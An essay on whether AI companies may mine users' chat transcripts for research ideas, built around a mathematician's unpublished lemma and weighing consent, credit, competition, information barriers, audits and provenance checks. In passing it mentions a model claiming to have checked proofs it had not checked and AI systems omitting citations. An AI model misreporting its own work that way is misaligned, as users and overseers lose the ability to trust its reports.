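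The comparison with a referee fails in some ways. An editor chooses the referee, knows who he is, and can stop using him if he misbehaves. The referee sees one manuscript at a time and can turn it down. A chatbot company is paid to process data and accepts whatever its users type in, so it couldn't follow the rule about declining similar work. The mathematician also has more choice than an author, since she can check the second step without a chatbot, while an author can hardly publish in a journal without referees.

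None of this makes it more acceptable for the company to use the lemma. Referees are usually unpaid, and it would be odd if a paid service owed its customers less than a referee owes an author. Although the company can't adopt the referees' rule about turning work down, it can still refrain from using what it sees, as they do.

According to *Science and Technology Daily*, Wellcome and other research funders forbid reviewers to upload confidential grant applications to AI models. A reviewer who does so breaks the rule even if the AI company never looks at the application.

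### A document editor and a consultant

A chatbot company's contract with its users is more like that of a shared document editor such as Google Docs. The provider stores drafts, checks their spelling, and may scan them for abuse. People write novels and business plans in these editors, and it would be a scandal if the provider searched their documents for a good plot and published it, even if plots don't belong to anyone.

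But a chatbot, unlike a document editor, may have supplied the second step itself, as GPT-5.6 supplied the core ideas for the cryptographers' proofs. The user's claim to credit is then weaker, although she still asked the question and recognised a good answer. The company's excuse for looking is weaker too, because if its model produced the idea once, the company can put the same problem to the model again without opening her chat. If the model produces the idea only after seeing her notes, the notes probably contributed substantially to it.

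A consultant is more like the chatbot in that he has to understand the client's problem to help. Consulting firms often advise companies that compete with each other. Clients accept this as long as the firm tells them about the conflict, puts separate teams on the rival accounts and keeps each client's plans confidential. The consultant may use what he has learned about running factories to help the next client, but he may not share the design of an unreleased car.

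Most consultants don't compete with their clients, though. An AI company that helps mathematicians with their proofs while its own agents work on the same problems is like a consulting firm that advises carmakers and also makes cars. Clients might still hire such a firm if it were good enough, but they would first want to know that it makes cars and who there could read their files.

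## Where is the line between training use and taking ideas?

A chatbot company needs a rule about what it may learn from its users' transcripts, just as a consulting firm that also makes cars would need one for its clients' files. The rule has to let the company improve its model but stop it from taking the mathematician's lemma. Six cases show where several simple, plausible tests go wrong.

1. **Practice problems.** Chats show that the model often fails at proofs by contradiction, so staff write new training problems of that kind.
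2. **Safety study.** Staff see in chats that the model claims to have checked proofs it hasn't checked, and they start a study of why.
3. **Growing field.** Bulk analysis shows that more and more users are asking about blow-up in fluids, and the company invests in that field.
4. **Novelty search.** Software ranks individual chats by how new their mathematics is. Staff take the best method, which is the mathematician's, and give it to the company's own agents.
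5. **Unnoticed method.** The mathematician's method enters the training data without anyone noticing, and a later model uses it to prove her theorem.
6. **Rumour.** Staff hear that somebody has proved the theorem, and they race to prove it themselves without opening any chat.

OpenAI has published work like the safety study, and its account of the Navier–Stokes proof matches the rumour case. When Buckmaster, Thom and Mestre raised the question of training, they were worried about something like the unnoticed method. Nobody has shown that this happened to them. There is no public evidence that any company has run a novelty search.

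Most people would accept the practice problems and the safety study, but few would defend the novelty search. A usable test should at least allow the first two and rule out the third.

A consent test forbids any use the user hasn't agreed to, and an identifiability test forbids using data that identifies her. A ban on human reading applies when a person opens her chat. The singling-out test depends on whether the company picked her particular idea out of her chats. The competition test depends on whether the company is pursuing the same result as she is, and the credit test on whether it can still name her as the source.

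The table applies each test separately, assuming that the mathematician has a consumer account with training switched on and plans to publish the theorem herself.

| Case | Consent | Identifiability | Human reading | Singling out | Competition | Credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Practice problems | Allows | Allows | Forbids if staff read the failed proofs | Allows | Allows | Allows; no idea to credit |
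| 2. Safety study | Allows | Allows without names | Forbids, as staff must read examples | Allows; staff pick out a fault, not an idea | Allows | Allows; no idea to credit |
| 3. Growing field | Allows | Allows unless the field is tiny | Allows | Allows if the categories are broad | Forbids if the company does its own research there | Unclear, as many people contributed |
| 4. Novelty search | Allows if "research" covers it | Allows without names | Allows if only software reads the chats | Forbids | Forbids | Allows if the company names her |
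| 5. Unnoticed method | Allows | Allows without names | Allows | Allows | Forbids | Forbids, as nobody knows whom to name |
| 6. Rumour | Allows; no chat involved | Allows | Allows | Allows if the rumour contains no method | Forbids | Allows if staff learn whose result it was |

### Consent

A consent test allows all six cases if the terms are broad enough. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) found that every major provider now trains on consumer chats by default. It didn't find widespread abuse, but it did find what Christakis calls "structural opacity". Stanford University (2025) described research on six American companies that feed users' inputs back into their models, and whose privacy documents were often unclear. Agreement to terms like these is poor evidence that a user would accept a novelty search.

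Asking her permission for mining specifically would address the novelty search, but not the case where a model uses her method without anyone noticing. A mathematician who knowingly allows training has agreed to that kind of use, though neither she nor the company could tell at the time which of her ideas, if any, a later model would use.

Some people also agree because they feel they have to. Will Wilson, who runs the debugging start-up Antithesis, told Semafor that companies have to use the labs' products to stay competitive, which means handing over all their intellectual property. He finds this very uncomfortable when the lab might be after their business, though he added that he isn't scared of Anthropic. *Black Box Absorption* (Cao, 2025) explains that this pressure is hard to resist because avoiding AI slows people down immediately, whereas the loss of an idea is uncertain, delayed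 and hard to see.

Refusing doesn't fully protect her either. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, warned in *Science and Technology Daily* that scientists' information may not be safe even if they opt out of training or never use AI systems. For example, a co-author could paste their shared draft into a chatbot.

European Union law accepts consent for some uses of data and not for others. Under Article 5(2) of the Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper may combine a person's data from several services with that person's consent. Article 6(2), which stops gatekeepers from using business users' non-public data to compete with them, has no exception for consent. The lack of an exception makes sense because a business that depends on a platform can hardly refuse its terms.

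### Names and readers

An identifiability test would allow the novelty search, because the company can delete the mathematician's name first and still get everything it wants. Deleting the name would even make her worse off in one way, since the company could no longer credit her. The test can also forbid fairly harmless uses, such as just counting the chats about a problem that only a dozen people work on.

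A ban on human reading does worse than any other test in the table. Staff who write practice problems usually need to look at some failed proofs, and nobody can study the model's false claims without reading a few. But the ban wouldn't stop the novelty search, because software could find the method, summarise it and pass it to the agents without anyone opening the chat.

Amazon's promise to the European Commission about sellers' data avoided this gap because it covered software as well as staff. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Vestager* compares the promise to a "data silo" and notes that algorithms largely drive Amazon's business decisions. A promise about employees alone would not have covered most of those decisions.

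### Credit

A credit test is easier to pass in the novelty search than in the case of the unnoticed method, because the company knows which chat the method came from. It could publish the theorem a month before the mathematician would have, thank her in a footnote, and pass. If it used her method without noticing, it would fail no matter how honestly it had acted.

Credit works well when everyone knows where an idea came from. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the Navier–Stokes problem, told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the story are Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, whose published work both teams had used. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had made their result public the day before, were the first to solve the forced Euler problem.

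None of this helps decide whether a company may use an idea its author hasn't published yet. If the company does use the idea, it owes her credit, but credit doesn't give her back the chance to publish first.

### Competition

Companies often compete with their own customers. Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026) gives Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple as examples, and argues that nothing is wrong with this in principle. The conflict of interest arises when a company supplies something its customers rely on and also uses it to compete with them. The paper argues that AI companies want to be "both trusted business partners and deadly commercial rivals".

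Brookings's main example is Cursor, a coding tool built largely on Anthropic's models. Cursor was one of Anthropic's best customers when Anthropic launched a rival tool, Claude Code, in February 2025. Brookings doesn't suggest that Anthropic read anyone's transcripts to do this. Anthropic hardly needed to, since it could have seen from its own sales figures that programmers were paying for help with code.

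A competition test is much too strict for research if it is the only test, because it would forbid the rumour case. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, quotes Sam Altman's explanation that OpenAI was curious whether its model could do it too. Willison thinks the company saw an opportunity to show how powerful its latest model was. Racing two mathematicians for that reason may be ungracious, but the company can't take an idea from a rumour that contains no mathematics.

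If the rumour had included the words "they're using an outside force", OpenAI would have had part of the method. Whoever passed that on might have broken a confidence, and OpenAI might have been wrong to use it. But a rule about users' chats couldn't have prevented this, because the information would have come from gossip.

The competition test is more helpful for the growing field. The same usage figures could lead a company to invest in fluid dynamics by building better tools for the people who study it, which serves them, or by setting its own agents to work on their problems, which competes with them.

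Usage figures may also be the more realistic worry for businesses. Holmes and Drew, in *Are AI Providers Really a Threat to Their Customers?*, think the real threat has more to do with high-level usage data and customers who voluntarily share their chats than with AI providers using corporate data to build competing products. The providers' own rivals have encouraged the fear of competing products.

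### Singling out an idea and competing with its author

Only two tests in the table, singling out and competition, give the expected answers for the practice problems, the safety study and the novelty search. These two tests mostly disagree about the other three cases. One could combine them and say that a company takes a user's idea when it picks that idea out of her chats and uses it to compete with her for the same result. Of the six cases, only the novelty search clearly meets both conditions.

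The combination also helps explain what is wrong with the novelty search. A company that has picked out the mathematician's method knows it is using someone's unpublished work, so it could have asked her. Because the company is competing with her, she loses whatever it gains by being first. Deleting her name, having software do the reading, or having lawyers define "research" broadly doesn't change this.

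In the table, singling out alone would do nearly as well. The competition condition matters for cases outside it. If staff noticed her method and wrote to offer her free computing power, they would have singled out her idea, but few people would object to the offer. (She might still ask why they had been reading her chats, which is a fair question about privacy.)

"Competing" has to include helping someone else compete. Otherwise a company could find the biologist's drug target in a chat and sell it to a pharmaceutical firm without breaking the rule. The machine-learning researcher's training method is a harder case. If the company only uses the method privately, she can still be the first to publish it. But if she had hoped to sell it to the company, the company has taken it without paying her, and it is fair to call that competition.

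A company could also meet the two conditions in separate steps. Cao suggests that companies might pick novel ideas for human review, because complex prompts help train more capable models. Suppose one team uses software to pick the most original mathematics for the training data, and months later another team uses the new model to work on open problems. The company has then both singled out the mathematician's method and competed with her, even though neither team did both, so the test has to apply to the company as a whole. Cao raises only a possibility, and offers no evidence that any company chooses chats in order to pursue the ideas in them.

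### The same harm with no one intending it

The mathematician loses as much in the unnoticed method as in the novelty search, because in both cases her theorem appears under someone else's name and she can't publish it first. A test that forbids only one of them seems to give more weight to the company's state of mind than to her loss.

Something similar happens among mathematicians. One of them hears an idea at a seminar, forgets where he heard it, and years later believes he thought of it himself. People don't usually call him a thief, but they expect him to correct the record when somebody reminds him. The law can be harsher. In 1976 an American court held George Harrison liable for copying the melody of "My Sweet Lord" from an older song, although the judge accepted that he had done it subconsciously.

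A company has less excuse than the forgetful colleague because it can foresee the risk. Suppose a later model picks up and uses a method from the chats of one researcher in 10,000. (Nobody has measured the real figure.) If 100,000 researchers allow training, the company should expect this to happen to about ten of them. It could truthfully tell each researcher that it was very unlikely to have used her method, even though it was almost certain to have used somebody's.

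The singling-out condition also gives the company a reason not to search its training data for users' earlier work, because it can then always say that it didn't know. But if a company suspects that a particular user's method helped its model and publishes without checking, its conduct is much closer to the novelty search than to an accident.

This objection shows that the combined test can't cover everything a company owes its users, but not that the two cases are the same. In the novelty search, somebody decides to use the mathematician's method against her, and a rule can forbid that. When the method goes unnoticed, nobody makes that decision, so the company can only reduce the risk beforehand and look for her work afterwards.

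### From a growing field to one person's method

Bulk analysis can turn into a search for new ideas with no clear dividing point. Suppose 50,000 mathematicians use a chatbot. Of these, 3,000 ask about the equations of fluids, 60 about blow-up, and two about producing a blow-up with an outside force. The fluids category is about as broad as those used by Liao and colleagues, who sorted scientists into seven fields, and it doesn't reveal anyone's idea. The outside-force category reveals a route that Buckmaster says almost nobody else was taking. Dividing that category by the kind of force would reveal part of the construction.

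A minimum cluster size would hide the smallest categories, but any particular minimum is somewhat arbitrary. A better test is what the company's own researchers could do with the description. Researchers who learn only that many people are interested in blow-up still have to find an approach. But if they learn which approach the specialists have chosen, the company has singled out an idea, even if it calls the result a trend.

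If the chats of the 60 people in the remaining category shifted towards checking proofs, the company could guess that a solution was close, much as people could from the rumour, without learning the method. But anybody in the field can hear a rumour, while only the company can see this shift, and only because the 60 people came to it for help.

The rules for platforms deal with this by dropping the singling-out condition. According to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2022), Amazon's promise covered both aggregate data and data about individual sellers. Article 6(2) also covers both. A similar rule for chatbots would let product teams use broad trends to serve users, but keep those trends from the teams and agents that do the company's own research. It would forbid more than taking ideas, and companies would lose some useful information. But it would be much easier to apply than a rule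 that requires deciding when a category has become an idea.

### Is training already appropriation?

Some critics would draw the line much earlier. Pharyngula's *The intellectual pick-pocket* (2026) describes a hypothetical guest who joins a laboratory, gets access to its data, talks with its members and helps them write up their results, then suddenly publishes a grand paper. The comparison fits the novelty search very well but training less well, because the guest knows whose data he used, while nobody at the company knows this in the case of the unnoticed method.

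Cao wants to protect the "idea unit", meaning the part of a proposal that makes it work, such as a decision rule or a way of framing the problem that leads to a solution. Rewording doesn't change it. If training generalises that part into a model's weights, other users may benefit from it, and its author no longer has it to herself. She can't trace where it went, so she has little to bargain with, while the company has the computing power and engineers to turn it into something valuable. On this view, the company has absorbed her idea by training on it, regardless of what anyone knows and even if the company never works on her theorem.

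Cao is right that changing the words doesn't protect the idea. But the paper describes what could happen to a user's idea without measuring how often it does, and the experiments on what models retain don't settle that question either. Cao wants users to be able to decide what happens to each idea, trace where it goes, and get recognition or payment if an idea they agreed to share improves a model, but doesn't call for an end to training. Someone who draws the line at singling out ideas and competing with users could accept much of this as a fair way to treat the unnoticed method, without calling that method stolen.

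### Is neither use appropriation?

Others would say that neither training nor mining takes anything from the mathematician, since nobody owns an idea and she still has hers. They could also argue that she has little reason to object when a model learns from her chats, because the model she uses may have learned from other people's.

This is convincing for the practice problems, which make the model better for everyone who struggles with the same kind of proof. For the unnoticed method, it depends on whether she can use the model trained on her chats. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes with an internal model that it described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. If a user's chats had helped train a model like that, she would have been competing against it before she could use it. She gets nothing in return from the novelty search.

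AI companies don't accept this argument when customers make it. Brookings points out that Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers from using its services to build a competing product. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had used it to test GPT-5 before release. A company with such a rule, even if it has good reasons for it, would struggle to explain why it may learn from its customers to compete with them.

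## What can users and developers reasonably expect of each other?

A fair arrangement has to allow for the fact that users can't see what happens to their chats after they send them, and that a company can't stop working on every problem its users mention. Since September 2026, mathematicians and AI companies have worked out some new norms, but most of them concern how a company should publish a result and barely cover where it may look for one.

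### The new norms are mostly about publishing

After the Fields medallists' letter, OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. The mathematicians instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. AGMAI has nine unpaid members, including Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten, and no power over any company's decisions. Hairer (2026) writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public, apart from "the obvious confidentiality requirements".

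OpenAI wrote in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, dated September 21, that the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. For its first job, the advisory group asked mathematicians how a company should release so many results and got over 600 replies.

AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. If they continue, it asks them to publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost. It also asks them to search the literature and cite the papers where the ideas first appeared, even if the model found those ideas independently.

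None of the steps for releasing a result mentions users' chats, but under one of them the company should document "how exactly AI came to be used on that particular problem". If a company had picked the problem because its users were making progress on it, an honest account would have to include that.

OpenAI followed part of this advice on October 6. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes a release with ten summaries of the model's reasoning, estimates of the computing power used and statistics on how many problems the model attempted. The announcement doesn't mention users' data or explain how OpenAI chose the problems. For its next release, on October 26, OpenAI asked outside experts to organise groups to understand the results, according to its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

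Two other statements are mainly about credit. *Science and Technology Daily* reports that a September 16 editorial in *Nature* urged AI companies to work with scientists on a reliable, transparent way of recognising contributions. The Leiden Declaration, a statement by mathematicians, recommends disclosing the use of AI and attributing work properly. *Scientific American* reports that the mathematicians also worry that technology companies will choose questions that show off their models. Better rules on credit would help researchers after a company had used their ideas, but wouldn't stop companies from using those ideas in the first place.

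No AI company is publicly known to have promised all its users that it won't use their chats to choose research problems. OpenAI's business agreement has much the same effect for its business customers, and Anthropic's promise about Clio covers only that system.

Regulators could press for more. In October, ten AI developers committed to improving data protection after an inquiry by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*). The regulator then turned to AI agents, and its official Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

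### A written ban on mining for ideas

The easiest thing a company could do is add a promise to its terms not to search transcripts, or summaries and labels made from them, for research problems or results to pursue itself, whether people or software do the searching. The promise would need exceptions for searches for faults in the company's own model and for users who have specifically agreed to let the company pursue their ideas.

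A company that doesn't search users' chats for research ideas would give up little by promising not to. Its research managers could no longer use trends in those chats to decide which problems to work on, but its product teams could still use those trends to improve the chatbot.

A written rule gives an employee grounds to refuse and a regulator a promise to enforce, though employees may still ignore it. Amazon already had a policy against using individual sellers' data when the *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2020 that employees had used such data to develop Amazon's own products.

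Wording the ban is harder. If the company promised not to use "anything made from" transcripts in its research, its researchers couldn't use any model trained on chats, and few companies would accept that. A workable ban therefore has to exempt ordinary training, so it can't protect the mathematician if a model picks up her method without anyone noticing.

### Information barriers

Investment banks had a similar problem long before AI companies did. The bankers who advise on a secret merger know things the bank's own traders could profit from, so the bank keeps the two groups apart and blocks each from opening the other's files. If a banker has to tell a trader about the merger, a compliance officer records it, and the trader may not trade those shares until the news is public.

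An AI company could do the same with its transcripts. Its research team and the team's agents would have no permission to search users' chats. Someone who reviewed chats about number theory couldn't join a number theory project for, say, a year. Researchers would see the results of bulk analysis only after someone outside the team had checked that the results were too broad to reveal anyone's approach.

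Anthropic says its molecular biology team has no access to user transcripts, so the company has at least part of such a barrier. It doesn't seem to have published how the barrier works or whether it applies to the team's agents.

The main difficulty is finding enough experts for two teams. Mathematicians are the best able to judge whether a chatbot's proof is wrong, but also the best able to exploit a user's lemma. A large company can hire enough of them, but a small one may have only three and would have to pay outside reviewers, which means showing the chats to more people.

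A barrier can also leak. A reviewer might mention over lunch that somebody has nearly settled a famous conjecture, and that could be enough to start a race to settle it first. And if the company trains a model on chats and then gives it to its research team, whatever the model learned gets past the barrier without anyone breaking a rule.

### Checking for users' work before an announcement

A provenance check is meant to catch what a ban and a barrier miss. Suppose a company's agents have just proved the mathematician's theorem. Before the company announced the proof, staff outside the research team would write down its main steps. Software would then look for similar passages in everything the model had trained on, everything the agents could read, and any chats the research staff had opened.

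The company has to search fewer of the chats it promised not to open than it might seem, because the check only has to cover data that could have influenced the result. It can leave the mathematician's chat alone if she opted out of training before she typed in the lemma, none of the exceptions applied, and nobody opened the chat or passed on a summary of it. Most of the chats it has to search are ones it has already trained on. The users who wrote them have accepted that software will process them, though perhaps not that a person will read them months later.

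A more serious danger is that researchers could use the check to mine chats for ideas. If the agents' proof had a gap, a researcher could search for a user who had filled it. To prevent this, the company could deposit a hash of the finished proof with an outside body before the search began. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file, so nobody could quietly improve the proof afterwards. The research team would learn only whether to publish, wait or add a credit.

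Software could do the first pass without anyone reading a chat, but it would make mistakes. Suppose the training data contains 10 million technical chats and, for each theorem, the software wrongly flags one in 100,000. That makes 100 false matches per theorem, so for a release of 100 theorems, somebody would have to look at about 10,000 passages from users whose work was unrelated to the results. A stricter setting would cut that number, but it would also miss more ideas that a model had reworded.

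An outside auditor could read the flagged passages, with names removed, under the same rule as a journal's referee. The company's mathematicians would then not see them. But the auditor would have to understand the mathematics, and in a small field anyone who does may be a rival of the user. The company would presumably also pay the auditor, so it would be better if a mathematical society chose who it was.

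The company could also search only when a user asks. After an announcement, the mathematician would name the result and give permission to search her account. This option costs the least and fits best with a promise not to open chats, but by the time of the announcement she has lost the chance to publish first.

She could instead leave a standing request to be warned about overlaps. The company might then have to tell her that it was about to announce her theorem, and she could quickly publish a sketch of her own. Other users might leave requests about every famous problem, hoping to get credit. The company could discourage that by asking for a dated draft with each request.

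The best approach would probably be for software to check the training data for important results, an outsider to read the closest matches, and the company to search other chats only if the users who wrote them asked. A match would still not prove that the model had learned the idea from a user.

### Answering a user who asks

When a researcher asks whether a company used her work, the company should tell her who opened her chats, what software analysed them, and whether the chats, or data made from them, were used to train the model in question, and up to what date. "We did not look up user data" is only a partial answer because it leaves out training. The company should also explain how it reached its answers and admit what it can't determine.

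Some questions are much easier to answer. Buckmaster asked OpenAI when it had sent its first prompt about the problem. OpenAI could presumably have found the answer in its own records within minutes. In the statement that Willison quotes, Buckmaster writes that OpenAI did not answer directly "for some time", and eventually agreed that it had sent the prompt in the past few days, after information about his work had reached the company.

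By October, OpenAI had given a fuller answer about training. According to Research POP, OpenAI said an investigation had confirmed that the recent Codex activity of both Buckmaster and Alpöge could not have influenced the model or the result. The September statement had left out Alpöge. But the newer answer covers only "recent" activity, not the earlier months, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how it investigated.

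A company with more than a billion users can't investigate every suspicion in this detail. It could reasonably limit full answers to people who name a published result and show that they were working on it beforehand. It would also have to verify that the person asking owns the account, or a rival could use the procedure to learn about the owner's work.

De-identified chats pose a problem because the company may no longer know whose they are. The mathematician could get around this by supplying a page of her draft for software to search for. If the software finds the page, the company can tell her without working out which account it came from.

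### Credit where there is overlap

AGMAI's rule about citing earlier papers could extend to unpublished work. If a check turns up the mathematician's lemma, the company should ask her how she wants to be credited before it names her, because a citation to her chat would reveal what she was working on. She might want to publish at the same time as the company, or to have a few months to finish her own paper.

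OpenAI made Buckmaster an offer of this kind. By Willison's account, it was willing to wait for him to publish, or to have him write a paper about OpenAI's result, but it ruled out Alpöge as a co-author because he works for a competitor. That may be a good reason not to write a paper with Alpöge, but it would not justify leaving out credit for what he had already done.

Mathematicians already acknowledge others who found the same result independently, and AGMAI asks companies to do so too. An overlap can therefore merit credit even if it doesn't prove influence and the person credited contributed nothing to the company's proof. AI systems often fail to credit even published work. After a test of AI models on research problems, the mathematician Lauren Williams told Scientific American that many citations were missing, and added, "If it was a human, one might call it plagiarism."

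Journals can also reduce the damage. Since 2018, *PLOS Biology* has been willing to consider a paper submitted within six months after a rival publishes the same finding. A policy like that wouldn't make the mathematician first, but a doctoral student could still publish a paper based on years of work.

### A separate opt-out for analysis

Companies could also let users turn off bulk analysis, as they can already turn off training. The setting would exclude their chats from studies of how people use the chatbot, and from any labels or summaries made for those studies. It wouldn't stop the company from scanning for abuse.

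The company's figures would lose some accuracy. If half of all mathematicians opted out but only 5% of everyone else did, the figures would understate mathematics by nearly half compared with other subjects. The company might also take longer to notice that the chatbot had become worse at proofs, which would hurt the mathematicians.

People who opt out still benefit from the faults that other people's chats reveal. This may seem unfair, but companies already accept the same thing with the training opt-out. A better objection is that most people never change their settings, so the choice would mainly protect those who already worry about their ideas. For programmes aimed at scientists, companies could leave analysis off until the participant turns it on.

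### How could anyone check?

A user has to take most of these promises on trust. Several measures can reduce how much trust she needs, but each leaves something unproved.

Anthropic already offers access records to eligible business customers. To make them harder to falsify, a company could include in each entry a hash of the previous one and regularly publish the latest hash. If anyone later changed or deleted an entry, the hashes would no longer match.

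The chain can't show that every access was logged. A record of which chats employees viewed may also miss searches by software, and it doesn't show what an employee did with what he read. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to offer these records to people with consumer accounts.

**Outside audits.** OpenAI and Anthropic both commission SOC 2 audits of their business products, in which an outside firm tests whether a company follows the security and privacy controls it has described. If a company listed a ban on searching chats for research ideas among those controls, the auditor could test the access permissions and examine a sample of searches. Otherwise, the audit would provide little evidence about whether the company does this.

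Audits can also miss serious problems. A settlement with the FTC required Facebook to hire an outside firm to assess its privacy controls every two years. In its assessment for early 2015 to early 2017, the firm found the controls effective, although Facebook had learned in December 2015 that an app developer had passed Facebook users' data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

Under zero retention, a company doesn't store users' chats, so it can't search them later. OpenAI offers this to qualifying API customers, and Anthropic offers it to some business customers. The policy makes some safety reviews harder, and users lose their chat history.

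An outsider can't watch a company delete something, however, or rule out that software extracted an idea while the chatbot was answering.

Whoever runs a server can normally read its memory. In confidential computing, the processor encrypts that memory with a key that it doesn't reveal even to the server's owner. Before sending the mathematician's lemma, her app requests from the processor a signed statement of exactly which software is running. If that software matches a published version, the app encrypts the lemma so that only that software can read it.

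Apple has used such a system, Private Cloud Compute, for some of its AI features since 2024, and Google announced a similar one, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. Ordinary ChatGPT and Claude chats are not publicly known to have this protection. It would be hard to combine with human safety review, and the companies would have to let outsiders inspect the software that handles the chats.

This is the strongest of the four methods because it limits what the company can see. But it works only if independent experts have checked that the published software doesn't copy anything, and if the processor is secure. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the security firm Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts secret keys from such processors using equipment costing less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server, which the company running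 it has.

Outsiders can also test companies without their cooperation. From July to November 2026, HD Moore and colleagues at the security firm Dragos put nearly two million fake secrets, such as keys to empty cloud accounts, into prompts. Each secret went to only one provider, so any attempt to use it showed where it had leaked (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*). Three providers had been breached without knowing it, and some resellers of AI services were logging prompts. Strangers used some of the cloud keys (BagheeraAltered, 2026, *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them*).

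The test shows that some providers' promises are unreliable, but it would be hard to repeat with research ideas. Testers can detect a stolen key when somebody tries it, whereas a company can pursue an idea in private for months. The idea would also have to be good enough to tempt the company, and most researchers with an idea that good would rather publish it.

### What users can do

The most useful precaution is to choose the right account before starting a project. A university's business account usually gives the mathematician the best contract. If she has only a consumer account, she can turn off training first. *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) covers the settings for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI. She should also avoid resellers, which may also keep her prompts.

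OpenAI's free programme for academics is a reasonable middle choice because it doesn't train on participants' chats by default, though it does allow analysis of them. Anyone comparing accounts should ask about analysis, storage and human review as well as training.

Users can hold back the key step of their research. Laurentino, the biologist, disguises the variable names in her code to hide what her experiments are about. The mathematician could similarly ask about a simpler statement with the same structure as her lemma.

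Withholding part of an idea gives it only limited protection. University at Buffalo's *Real-time privacy leak detection could make AI chats safer* (2026) describes research that found harmless-looking prompts can reveal people's intentions and personal circumstances. Research ideas probably leak in much the same way. If the mathematician asks for help with every step except the second, she shows fairly precisely what that step must do, and a strong model might supply it. If she hides more, the chatbot can't help her much.

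**Keeping dated records.** Scientists could prove priority without revealing a discovery long before computers. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, and he gave the solution two years later. The mathematician can now do the same with a hash, which she computes from her draft and posts publicly. If there is a dispute, she releases the draft, and anyone can check that it matches the hash.

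The hash proves only that she had the draft by that date. To prove that the company saw it, she also needs her transcript, which she should save elsewhere before she deletes the chat. If she includes the saved transcript in the file she hashes, nobody can accuse her of editing it after the announcement.

**Running a model locally.** Anybody can download an open-weight model. If the mathematician runs one on her own machine, without connecting it to outside services, no AI company receives her chat. The best open-weight models are still somewhat behind the best closed ones, and a local model may lack some features of a hosted service, as Research POP notes.

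That may not matter much for checking one step of a proof. But the largest open models are far too big for an ordinary laptop, so she would need a powerful server, perhaps at her university. A smaller model would be further behind. If she used an open model through a website, she would again be sending her lemma to a company.

Samuel Mehr, the hearing researcher who bans uploads of protected information, also advises his students not to use commercial language models in any part of their research. According to *Science and Technology Daily*, he thinks handing over intellectual property is very risky if you can't tell what a third party will do with it. His position is coherent, but students who follow his advice also lose help with tasks that reveal nothing.

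Few researchers seem to have gone that far. According to Research POP, those in Howarth's report for *Science* have become more interested in how companies handle their data, rather than simply giving up AI. Nobody seems to have measured how many scientists have changed their habits since the disputes.

Funders have acted to protect grant applicants, who have no say in which chatbots their reviewers use. Two American funders have rules similar to Wellcome's ban on uploading grant applications. The National Institutes of Health has barred its reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications since 2023, and the National Science Foundation forbids its reviewers to upload proposals to AI tools it hasn't approved.

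### What remains the company's responsibility

A company can fairly expect users to follow rules like these and to keep other people's manuscripts out of their chats. If a researcher says publicly that she suspects the company of using her work, she should say what kind of account she had and when she changed the settings, since she can find that out more easily than anyone else outside the company. She should also accept that the company may have been working on the same problem for its own reasons.

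But a company shouldn't answer her by pointing out that she could have opted out. She may have agreed to help improve a chatbot without agreeing to let its maker publish her theorem. She also can't inspect the training data, see who searched the transcripts or find out how the company chose its problems. If the company wants people to believe that it found a result independently, it has to keep records that would show this, starting before there is a dispute.

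Users' precautions also don't protect a co-author who never used the chatbot. He has no account, settings or contract with the company, so he depends entirely on what it does with other people's chats.
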